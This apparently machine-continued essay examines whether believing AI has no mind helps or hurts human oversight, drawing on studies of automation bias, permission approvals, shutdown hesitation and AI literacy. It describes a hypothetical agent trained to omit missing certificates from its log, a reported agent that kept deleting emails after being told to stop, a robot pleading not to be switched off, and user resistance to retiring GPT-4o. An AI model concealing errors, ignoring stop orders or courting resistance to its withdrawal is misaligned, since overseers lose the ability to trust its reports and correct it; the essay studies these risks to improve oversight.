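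Vinas and colleagues describe how following a machine can hide its mistakes. Physicians who rarely treat patients in one group see few of them recover after treatment, which seems to confirm that the drug doesn't suit them. Something similar could happen in the pump office if a reviewer opened certificates only for suppliers the model had marked as doubtful. She would find problems only there and conclude that the model was good at telling reliable suppliers from unreliable ones. To test the model, she would have to check some of the suppliers it had approved.

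The physicians had some excuse, since they knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to expect a useless classification. The researchers also measured attitudes to AI in general, and people can like or dislike AI whether or not they think it has a mind.

The students in van Gerwen and colleagues' study showed the opposite mismatch between stated views and behaviour. They thought the algorithm no more biased than the human analyst, but rejected more of its recommendations. An employer therefore can't rely on a survey of reviewers' opinions of a model to find out whether they are checking its work, even if the answers sound sceptical.

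### The missing experiment

Comparing an AI with a human adviser changes many beliefs at once, including beliefs about accuracy, responsibility and motives. A direct test would give everyone the same machine and the same reports, and change only what they believed about its mind. One group of reviewers in the pump office could read an essay arguing that the model has no thoughts, feelings or intentions and never could. Another could read an equally long essay arguing that it may have all three, and a third could read about the history of pumps. The essays would not mention how the model works or what mistakes it makes, because Chen and colleagues' machine video may have helped people by explaining those things.

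The researchers would then have to check that the essays had worked, by asking reviewers to rate the model's intelligence, feelings and intentions separately and to estimate how many of its reports were wrong. Lowering belief in machine feelings could be difficult, because people who had not seen the companion video rated language models' emotional capacities at only 1.62 out of 7. It may be easier to raise belief in one group and compare it with the rest. An essay is unlikely to create a lifelong conviction, so researchers should also measure reviewers' existing beliefs some weeks earlier, perhaps with Giger and colleagues' scale, and see whether these predict the same behaviour.

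The essays might affect checking mainly by changing how accurate people expect the model to be. To test this, half of each group should learn the model's true error rate. If the essays affect checking only among people who don't know the error rate, disbelief probably works by changing how many mistakes people expect.

The model's accuracy should vary too, with one report in four wrong for some reviewers and one in twenty for others. Reviewers should be able to find every error by opening a document, and the researchers should record who opens it. Some reports could misquote a pressure rating, and others could contradict themselves. A third group could have every figure right but bury one supplier's failed test in a footnote. These would be worth including because people who deny that the model has motives may be less likely to look for that kind of slant. Langer and colleagues propose using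 signal detection for unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, so the same measures would work for both.

Reviewers should not have to give their own verdict before seeing the model's, because this makes them do work that a careless reviewer would skip. *Beyond AI advice* does ask for a first answer, and it calculates sensitivity from cases where that answer differs from the AI's, which avoids counting agreement that would have happened anyway.

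The experiment also needs to control whether people get feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people who learned the right answer after each conversation relied on an always-right assistant 67 per cent of the time and an always-wrong one 21 per cent. Without feedback, the always-right assistant persuaded people 38 per cent of the time and the always-wrong one 48 per cent. Feedback could hide any effect of beliefs about minds. Many overseers rarely learn which reports were wrong, so the main version of the experiment should give no feedback.

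The table shows how to read the main results for reviewers who became more convinced that the model has no mind.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Effect of disbelief |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Unchanged | They catch more errors without rejecting more right reports |
| Unchanged | Lower | They refuse more reports, right and wrong |
| Unchanged | Higher | They let more reports through, right and wrong |
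| Lower for slanted reports only | Unchanged | They overlook favouritism but check figures as well as before |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Disbelief makes little difference, if the study is large enough to tell |

The study would not have to be enormous. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between two groups, each group needs about

n = 16 × variance / difference²

reviewers. Suppose that each reviewer checks 40 reports, 10 of them wrong, and that the variance of their d′ scores is 0.5, half of it from luck and half from real differences in skill. Detecting a difference of 0.25 in d′, about the size of the gap in the table of Chen and colleagues' results, would take about 130 reviewers per group. A difference of 0.1 would take about 800. Rare errors make the work much longer, because when only one report in twenty is wrong, each reviewer has to read 200 reports to meet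 ten errors.

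## Supervising AI agents: expecting concealment, stepping in and taking responsibility

Nearly all the experiments so far were about advice, which has no effect until someone accepts it. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps by itself, for example by sending emails, editing files or spending money. Some agents ask for permission at certain steps and others don't. Suppose the pump company replaces its report-writing model with an agent that writes to suppliers, updates the list of approved firms and places orders. The reviewer now has to judge whether the agent's account of its actions is honest, stop it when it goes wrong, and take responsibility for what it buys. Believing that the agent has no mind could make her better at one of these jobs and worse at another.

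### Expecting concealment

The reviewer has to decide how far to rely on the agent's log of its actions. If she is sure that the agent has no mind, she may reason that it has no goals and therefore nothing to hide. She would then consider that the log might be wrong, as a pressure gauge might be, but not that the agent might be using it to deceive her.

Dennett's idea of the intentional stance helps explain what is wrong with this reasoning. He described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. People can work from its physics, as when they expect a dropped phone to fall. They can work from its design, as when they expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. Or they can take the intentional stance, which means working out what the thing ought to believe, given the information it has, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. They then predict that it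 will do whatever would best get it what it wants if those beliefs were true.

One of Dennett's examples was a chess computer. Nobody can trace its calculations during a game, but a player who leaves her queen undefended can predict that the computer will take it by assuming that it wants to win and has seen the queen. The prediction is just as good if the computer feels no desire. Dennett thought that having beliefs was little more than being reliably predictable in this way, but someone who disagrees can still use the method.

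The reviewer's argument depends on two meanings of "goal". A goal can be something one wants, and perhaps only a mind can want things. But a system can also have a goal in the sense that it keeps adjusting what it does until it reaches a particular result, as a chess computer does with checkmate, and concealment requires only this second kind of goal.

Suppose developers train the pump agent by rewarding it for every supplier file it closes that nobody reopens. Reviewers reopen a file when the agent records a missing certificate in the log. The agent therefore earns more reward when it leaves missing certificates out, and training makes such omissions more common. This doesn't require the agent to feel anything or want to deceive anyone, so an agent with no mind could still hide problems from its reviewers.

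A reviewer who believes that models don't want anything can still recognise this possibility and check the agent's log against the company's emails and bank statements.

The intentional stance can also mislead a reviewer. If she borrows too much from human psychology, she may expect the agent to hesitate before lying, or to stop at something a decent clerk would be ashamed to do. She would do better to ask which results its training rewarded. Believing that a machine has a mind doesn't guarantee suspicion either. Myers and Everett's participants expected a more intelligent AI to have better motives, and a reviewer who thought the agent was loyal to her would have little reason to check its log.

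Whether disbelief in machine minds harms oversight depends on how many people conclude that an agent without a mind has nothing to hide. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 63 per cent said they sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. They did not say whether they suspected deception or only bugs, and someone who thinks agents have no minds could easily suspect bugs.

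People also seem able to find a machine threatening without thinking that it feels. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient, both or neither. Reading about an autonomous AI increased how threatening people found AI more than reading about a sentient one did. Describing the AI as sentient also led participants to think it more autonomous, so they didn't fully separate the two ideas. The experiments measured how threatening people found AI in general, and no participant had to supervise one. Describing the AI as autonomous had no effect on the AI policies people supported, so feeling threatened didn't lead them to demand more control.

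No study yet appears to show that people who deny machine minds supervise agents better or worse than other people do. The expectation that deniers will miss concealment is based on the argument above and on experiments in which people were less suspicious of a machine seller because they saw no motive in it.

### Stepping in

The clearest advantage claimed for disbelief in machine minds arises when someone has to switch a machine off. A person who thinks that the machine can suffer, or that it wants to go on existing, has a reason to hesitate that a disbeliever lacks.

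In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested how people behave when a robot asks them not to switch it off. Eighty-five people, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week of activities and answering its questions about their preferences. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants, claiming for instance that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself, while with others it kept to the task and only confirmed each answer.

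The experimenter then told participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off. The robot begged about half of them not to, saying it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen of these 43 people left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. The researchers asked all 14 why they had left it on. Eight said they felt sorry for the robot, and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Other reasons included curiosity and a fear of doing something wrong.

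The people who did switch the robot off took longer if it had pleaded with them. The table gives the average delay in seconds.

| | Robot pleaded | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| After a sociable conversation | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| After a machine-like conversation | 14.4 | 4.3 |

When the robot pleaded, people who had had the machine-like conversation with it took the longest on average to switch it off, which is the opposite of what we would expect if treating a robot as a mere machine made people quick to do so. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the sudden display of fear clashed with the impression these people had already formed, and that they needed time to make sense of it. A supervisor who doesn't believe machines have minds could hesitate for the same reason if a dull office agent suddenly showed fear. The group's average is uncertain, though, because its delays varied enormously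 and a few very long ones may have raised it.

Horstmann and colleagues also measured negative attitudes towards robots. People with strongly negative attitudes took about as long to switch off a pleading robot as a silent one, while people with mildly negative or positive attitudes took longer when it pleaded. Disliking robots is different from denying that they have minds, so this result doesn't show that disbelief helps. One item on the scale was "Something bad might happen if robots developed into living beings", and someone certain that this could never happen would hardly worry about it. The researchers asked participants how alive and how human-like the robot seemed, but didn't analyse whether those ratings predicted who switched it off.

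Leaving the robot on also did no harm, and participants were allowed, but not told, to switch it off. People given clear instructions have behaved very differently. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which participants had to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks. The participants showed compassion for the robot, but all of them went to the maximum voltage, compared with 40 per cent in the corresponding experiment with a human victim. In another study, everyone who was told to destroy a small robot with a hammer did so. An overseer may therefore follow a written rule about when to stop an agent, whatever she believes the agent feels.

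### The protests over GPT-4o

User objections can also make it hard for a company to withdraw a system. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the old model within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from that month. One user wrote that the model was "not just LLM, code to me". About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to the model, for example as a friend, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes.

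*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which would make their attachment a safety problem. Users could become attached just by enjoying the model's company for long enough, even if it never pleaded like Nao or intended anything. If the warning is right, users who are certain that the model has no mind should be less likely to resist when its makers need to withdraw it.

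But many of the protesters' reasons didn't require a belief in the model's mind. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag up to March 2026 and had a smaller language model classify them. About 22,900 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37 per cent cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 29 per cent users' rights or the fairness of the decision, and 28 per cent the lack of an equally good replacement. A post could have two reasons. A novelist who thinks GPT-4o is a mindless text generator may still be furious to lose it because it suited her. Even trust and emotional support can matter to someone who doesn't believe the model feels anything, just as people can find comfort in talking to a diary.

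Lai's results also suggest that the way OpenAI made the change mattered. Rights came up in 28 per cent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, against 15 per cent of other posts, but the language of friendship and grief was not significantly more common in them. OpenAI might therefore have reduced some of the anger by giving people notice, without changing anyone's view of machine minds. When it finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice. Wu found that posting peaked around that time, so notice didn't prevent a protest.

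The protesters were a small and self-selected group. Lai's sample of posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. OpenAI also presented the replacement as an upgrade, and people might have reacted differently if told the old model was dangerous. The episode shows that users' objections can delay a model's withdrawal, but not how much of this delay was due to belief in the model's mind.

### Someone has to be watching

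To stop an agent, an overseer must notice a problem as well as be willing to act:

chance of stopping it = chance of noticing × chance of acting after noticing

Suppose a reviewer who believes in machine minds acts on 70 per cent of the problems she notices, the rate at which Horstmann and colleagues' participants switched off the pleading robot, while a disbeliever acts on every problem he notices. If the believer notices 80 out of 100 problems, she stops 56. The disbeliever has to notice more than 56 to do better. Disbelief could therefore remove all hesitation and still make oversight worse, if it made people pay much less attention.

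There is little direct evidence on whether believing that machines have no minds affects how well people supervise AI agents. In Waytz and colleagues' driving simulator, people saw more of a mind in the car with a name than in the one without, but they spent about as much time looking away in both. The best other evidence is on how often people let agents act without looking, which researchers have usually explained by habit, workload and poor design.

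Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. According to a figure cited by Salerno and colleagues, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 per cent of these requests. We can tell little from this figure alone about how carefully users check them, because most requests from a decent agent deserve approval. If 95 in 100 requests were harmless, a perfect overseer would approve those 95.

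In their own survey, 48 per cent of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said that they read requests carefully, 34 per cent that they skimmed them and 21 per cent that they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Because these are self-reports, the true figures are probably worse. An interviewee who sometimes bypassed the requests explained that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

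Experience seems to have a similar effect in usage data. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that the share rises to over 40 per cent by a user's 750th session. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before then, in which case the rise would overstate how much individual users change.

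Users who approve everything in advance may still be watching the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupt agents more often. They seem to watch the work as it happens instead of examining each request. Whether that is safer depends on how fast the agent can do damage and whether it stops when told to. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and carried on after she told it to stop.

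Some approvals go wrong because the request lacks the information people need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents' handling of files, and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, an agent may ask to run a short, routine-looking command that starts a script, and the script could do almost anything. A reviewer who believed that the agent was plotting against her would learn no more from that request than one who believed it had no mind.

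Workload can't be the whole explanation. Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task they had given it. One group approved or rejected every action as it came up. Another group first set general rules on spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They could allow each of these, forbid it or have the agent ask.

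The people who set rules had fewer requests to answer, 11 on average instead of 18, but they let through 148 overreaching actions, or about 60 per cent, which was about 20 percentage points more than the group that decided case by case. In 133 of the 148 cases, the agent had asked and the person had said yes. If fatigue were the only problem, fewer requests should have meant better decisions. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Some may also have liked the extra things the agent offered to do. Yan's groups differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show why the rule-setters let more through.

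None of these studies measured beliefs about machine minds. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent at requests they hadn't expected. Disbelief in machine minds can't explain those differences, because it doesn't change from one request to the next. It could still make someone a little more or less careful with every request.

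### Taking responsibility

In December 2020, Stanford Medical Center included only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians in its first round of Covid vaccinations, though many residents were treating Covid patients. Its leaders apologised and blamed a "very complex" algorithm. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) uses the case to introduce the worry that people who see a mind in an AI may make it a scapegoat, blaming it for harm and blaming the humans in charge less. An overseer who expects the agent to be blamed has less reason to watch it.

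Disbelief could protect against this, because it makes little sense to hold something morally responsible if it can't understand what it does. But Stanford's leaders could blame their algorithm without claiming that it had a mind, because the old excuse "the computer did it" only implies that nobody could have known.

Joo tested the worry in three studies based on incidents like this one. In the first, 180 people read about cases such as a photo app that labelled African Americans as gorillas, and divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. The AI received only about 8 per cent on average. Each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale was associated with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 fewer for the company.

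In the other two studies, Joo varied how much of a mind the AI seemed to have. Some participants read about an anonymous AI, and others about one with a name and hobbies, such as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who enjoys hiking and has a dog. In both studies, people blamed the AI more when it had a name and hobbies. This fits earlier findings, reviewed in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, that people blame human-like and autonomous robots more. Waytz and colleagues found the opposite for Iris, but another driver was at fault in that crash.

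The evidence that humans then escape blame is much weaker, and it depends on how Joo asked participants to assign blame. In the third study, participants again had to make the shares add up to 100 per cent. The AI's share rose from 6 to 10 per cent and the company's fell from 29 to 23, but this format means that any extra blame for the AI must be taken from another party. In the second study, participants rated each party separately, and the company received slightly more blame when the AI seemed to have a mind (6.0 against 5.6 out of 7), though the difference wasn't significant. The third study's results are also fragile because Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would have given p-values of about 0.08 and 0.09.

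In the third study's story, an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old. The algorithm and the company's AI management team, whose role resembles an overseer's, made the final decisions on whether videos were safe for children. Participants assigned the team 31 per cent of the responsibility when the AI was anonymous and 30 per cent when it was called Tony and played the guitar. Seeing more of a mind in the AI barely reduced the responsibility assigned to the people who shared these decisions with it.

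All of these participants were judging other people. Overseers may be more tempted to find a scapegoat when they would otherwise take the blame themselves. *Blame the Machine?* (Maasland and Weißmüller, 2022) tested whether people hand unpleasant decisions to a machine. Its 288 participants in Germany imagined being a manager who had to predict how well employees would perform. Some read that the company would promote the employees with the best predictions, and others that it would dismiss those with the worst. All of them could make the predictions themselves or leave them to an algorithm about as accurate as people.

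If people used the algorithm to avoid blame, they should have delegated dismissals to it more often than promotions. Twenty-five per cent delegated dismissals and 21 per cent delegated promotions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 15 per cent delegated after watching the algorithm make predictions, some of them wrong, compared with 30 per cent of those who hadn't watched it. People who were more confident in the algorithm also delegated more. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone saw a mind in it. The employees were fictional, so participants had little blame to avoid, and a manager dismissing a real colleague may be more tempted to delegate.

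An overseer can also accept responsibility and still do the job badly. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task in a team than alone. They asked 42 students to look for scratches, cracks and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred, and participants had to move a small window over them to see each part clearly, so the researchers could record where they looked. Some participants worked alone, while the others received boards that a robot called Panda had supposedly already checked and marked. Panda's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects.

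People who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of these five defects, and those who worked after the robot found 3.3. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to be one-tailed and the study had few participants, so the result needs confirming. Yet the two groups uncovered about the same area of the boards and spent about the same time on them. Both groups also said they felt responsible, to a similar degree, and reported trying about equally hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working after the robot looked at the defects without taking them in. A manager who tracked how long reviewers spent on each file, or asked whether they took the job seriously, would not have noticed the problem.

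The researchers didn't measure whether participants saw a mind in Panda. Disbelief could plausibly reduce loafing or increase it. Someone who sees the robot as a tool may not feel part of a team, and so may have no teammate to rely on. But she may also feel less watched. For that reason, Onnasch and Panayotidis predicted in an earlier study that people would loaf more beside a robot than beside a human, although they found no difference in how much work people did.

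People also loaf when their partner is human. Cymek and Manzey had previously found that when two people checked chemical products one after the other, the second person checked less often over time if the first made almost no mistakes, and so missed more defects than someone working alone. In both experiments, the first checker had a nearly perfect record. If that record is what makes people stop paying attention, the pump reviewer will be least attentive after the agent has gone months without a mistake, whether or not she thinks it has a mind.

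## Whether knowing how AI fails works better than denying it a mind

Suppose the pump company's safety manager can add one sentence to the reviewers' instructions, either "The model does not really understand what it writes" or "The model invents citations, so open each one". Both warn reviewers to be careful, but only the second tells them what to do.

The first sentence is as true of the model's right reports as of its wrong ones, so it can't help a reviewer tell them apart. By itself, it can only make her slower to accept any report, which lowers her criterion without improving her sensitivity. Opening a citation does help, whatever she thinks about machine minds, because she will find the certificate only if it is real.

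Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention lawyers who unknowingly submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. The lawyers could have been certain that the model had no mind and still filed the brief. Looking up any one of the six cases would have revealed the problem.

Some specific warnings are more useful than others. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures of whether a type of error is worth teaching:

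coverage = errors that fit the warning / all errors

error ratio = wrong outputs that fit the warning / right outputs that fit it

Suppose that 20 of 100 pump reports are wrong, and that the model converts a pressure rating from one unit to another in 15 reports and gets 10 of them wrong. A warning about conversions then has a coverage of 50 per cent and an error ratio of 2. A reviewer who opened the certificates for only those 15 reports would find 10 errors, whereas 15 reports chosen at random would contain about three.

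"The model does not really understand" applies to all 100 reports, the 20 with errors and the 80 without. Its error ratio is therefore 20/80, or 0.25, the same as for the reports as a whole, so it gives her no reason to open one certificate before another.

General doubt still has the advantage of applying to mistakes nobody has listed yet. A reviewer who has checked every conversion may read the other 85 reports less closely because she feels she has dealt with the problem, even though those reports contain half the errors.

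### Why a machine can seem magical

In most of the seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), people who knew less about AI were keener to use it or to have it do things for them. Yet when the researchers asked 36 executives at an insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

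In one study, 1,006 Americans took a 25-question test on AI and said whether they would rather have a human or an AI do five tasks, such as inventing a recipe or thinking up a funny story. People who got ten more questions right had, on average, a preference for AI about one point lower on a seven-point scale. People with lower scores also agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems magical". This difference statistically accounted for between a tenth and a third of the link between test scores and preference for AI.

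Tully and colleagues explain this through awe, the feeling people have when something exceeds their understanding of the world. Someone may assume that predicting which jokes others will find funny takes a sense of humour. If a machine does it and she can't see how, the machine seems either to have a sense of humour or to have done something like magic. Someone who knows that a program can find patterns in thousands of rated jokes sees no mystery in it, and so feels less awe.

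On this account, a firm belief that machines have no minds may not protect people from awe. If someone is sure that a machine can't have a sense of humour, and then watches it do a task that she thinks requires one, she has seen something she considers impossible. She might be more amazed than someone who thought the machine did have a sense of humour. This is speculation, because Tully and colleagues measured how magical AI seemed to people, not whether they thought it had a mind.

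People may also rely on AI out of awe, not only because they think it is capable. In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI were slightly more interested in using it, even though they thought it less capable and feared it more.

The pattern reversed for tasks that didn't seem to need human qualities. Another 1,006 people considered either ten tasks that seemed to need them, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, or ten that didn't, such as checking the outlet's facts and sources. People who got five more answers right on a 17-question test had, on average, a preference for AI about 0.6 points lower for the first kind of task and 0.4 points higher for the second. Comparing pressure ratings with certificates is much more like the second kind, so teaching reviewers about AI could make them more willing to leave that work to a model.

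Being willing to use AI is also different from failing to check its work. In a study of 234 students, those who knew less about AI were more willing to use it for written assignments. The options included not using it, using it and checking the facts, and submitting its work unchanged. But the researchers averaged the answers into one score, which doesn't show who would have checked. They also measured what students already knew rather than teaching them about AI, so other differences between the groups could explain the results.

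### Teaching people how models work and where they fail

Experiments on teaching people how AI fails have had mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned students in their last year of high school either to read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly, or to a control group. The students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1 per cent of the time, and reading the text did not significantly reduce this.

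According to a University of Warwick summary of the study, students who had read the text were more likely to reject correct suggestions. If they still accepted about as many wrong suggestions as before, they had become more suspicious without getting better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. This is the same problem as with "The model does not really understand", even though the text was about how the system works and required no view on minds. A general account of a system's limits may not help a student decide which answers to doubt.

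Longer teaching that includes practice has worked better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a two-hour workshop that taught middle-school students how language models work, why they make things up or flatter users, and habits such as asking follow-up questions. Students then worked on science tasks with a language model. Of these students, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not, according to AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*. Those who had attended asked follow-up questions more often (59 per cent against 28) and judged more accurately whether the model's answers were correct.

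Overseers need better judgment of answers, which Puppart and Aru's text did not produce. The workshop combined explanations with practice, so we can't tell from its result which of them helped. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* argues for teaching both and cautions that two hours are unlikely to produce lasting expertise. Chen and colleagues' short "machine" video, which explained how models predict words, helped people notice contradictions but not wrong answers.

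Stringham and colleagues taught people about particular failures. Twenty volunteers, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, saw multiple-choice questions and said whether they would use an AI model for each. They then learned descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting where the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (d = 0.88).

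The lessons also led people astray on some subjects. The table shows how often participants judged correctly whether the model would fail.

| Subject of the question | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Participants seem to have applied some descriptions to the wrong questions. Most subjects can have had only one or two questions, so the individual rows are unreliable. There was also no untaught group, and some participants might have improved just from seeing the questions twice.

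An earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues used the same descriptions and found that people answered no more accurately with the model's help after the lesson. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone can know a model is likely to be wrong and still not know the right answer. A pump reviewer is better off, because once she knows which figures to doubt, she can look them up.

Specific warnings also go out of date. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school maths problem on which a model was wrong at least once in three attempts. They left out one type with no right answers. For GPT-3.5 they found five types, which accounted for 37.6 per cent of its errors. For the more capable GPT-4o they found only one, which accounted for 11.2 per cent, so someone who avoided using GPT-4o for that type of problem would still have met nearly nine-tenths of its errors. Both models are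 old, but the comparison suggests that as models improve, their remaining mistakes may be harder to describe in a short list. A company would have to keep checking a sample of reports to learn what its current model gets wrong.

Knowing the subject helps too. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online judged tutoring decisions with suggestions from an AI. When the AI gave only a label and the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the online recruits 75.5 per cent. When the AI also gave its reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Expertise therefore gave the tutors limited protection, which a plausible argument from the AI may have weakened.

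*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found something similar among undergraduates doing programming tasks. Students who knew more about programming were better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones, as were those who enjoyed demanding thought (r = 0.37 for both). Each correlation accounts for about 14 per cent of the differences between students. For the pump company, teaching a reviewer to read a test certificate may help as much as teaching her how language models work.

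### Knowing more and overestimating oneself

Knowledge about AI can also make people too sure of themselves. Usually, the people who are worst at a task overestimate their performance the most, which is called the Dunning-Kruger effect. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which this pattern disappeared when people used ChatGPT. People of all skill levels overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew more about AI did so more than novices. The researchers suggest that people tended to trust the system's answers without reflecting on or rechecking them.

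An accurate course on AI errors could still do harm if it made reviewers so confident they would notice an error that they stopped checking sooner. But people who overestimate how well they did don't necessarily accept more wrong answers, and those who know more about AI may overestimate their performance and still do better than novices.

The undergraduates in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* could partly tell how much they over-relied on AI (r = 0.36). But in the workshop study, students' confidence with AI did not predict how well they used it. A company that wants to know whether its training worked should therefore plant errors in the reports and count how many the reviewers find, which would tell it much more than asking them how prepared they feel.

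### Answering before the machine does

A company can also change how reviewers work without changing their beliefs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes methods that teach people how reliable a system is from methods that make them consider the evidence for themselves. The second group includes "cognitive forcing", which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied in 2021. It interrupts the habit of accepting advice, for example by asking people for their own answer before they see the machine's.

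A first answer helps because it gives the reviewer something to compare with the model's. Suppose again that the model reaches the wrong verdict on 20 of 100 suppliers. Before seeing each verdict, the reviewer looks quickly through the supplier's file and decides whether it meets the standard. She is wrong 15 per cent of the time, and her mistakes have nothing to do with the model's. Since there are only two possible verdicts, the number of disagreements will be about

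20 × 0.85 + 80 × 0.15 = 17 + 12 = 29

If she then opens the certificates for those 29 suppliers, she will find 17 of the model's 20 errors, compared with only 10 when she followed the warning about unit conversions. But she has had to look at all 100 files, which is much of the work the model was supposed to save. She will also find fewer errors if the things that mislead the model, such as a badly scanned certificate, also mislead her.

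The method only works if she treats a disagreement as a reason to look more closely, and people often give in instead. In the population quizzes run by Colombatto, Mizrak and their colleagues, participants answered first and still often switched when the advice disagreed, without becoming noticeably more accurate. They might have done worse without answering first, but neither experiment included a group that saw the advice straight away. Neither gave people a document to consult, either. Telling her to answer first would probably work better if she were also told to open the certificate whenever the two verdicts differ.

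Some reviewers will also type a guess to get past the first step. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the 2021 work as finding that people who are less inclined towards demanding thought over-rely on AI more often. These people would gain the most from thinking first, but requiring an answer doesn't ensure that they think about it.

Asking people for their own answer first suits decisions with a right and a wrong option better than it suits writing, where stopping someone at every sentence would make the tool nearly useless. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) tested a less disruptive approach, telling people about values the AI might have, and found that they relied on it less. This is some evidence against the idea that disbelief in machine minds makes people careful, because the warning attributed something like a point of view to the machine.

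The warning may have worked because people then knew to look for text that promoted an opinion they didn't share. A writer who is certain that machines can't have values might dismiss the warning, although a model's text can favour one side without the model wanting anything. Relying less on the AI isn't necessarily better, since the warned writers may have rejected good suggestions along with slanted ones.

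### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act, the main European law on artificial intelligence, is concerned with what overseers know and can do. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies to high-risk systems, such as those for biometric identification. Their providers must supply them in a way that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

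- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of their possible tendency towards automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or similar procedure.

The first item comes closest to "The model invents citations, so open each one", because a provider that knows about such a weakness could hardly help overseers understand the system's limitations without mentioning it. The second may achieve less. In Puppart and Aru's study, students who had read about ChatGPT's limits and proper use adopted its wrong suggestions about as often as students who hadn't read about them. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus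 on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider can warn about automation bias in the manual, but the employer decides how much time a reviewer has for each report.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product-safety legislation.

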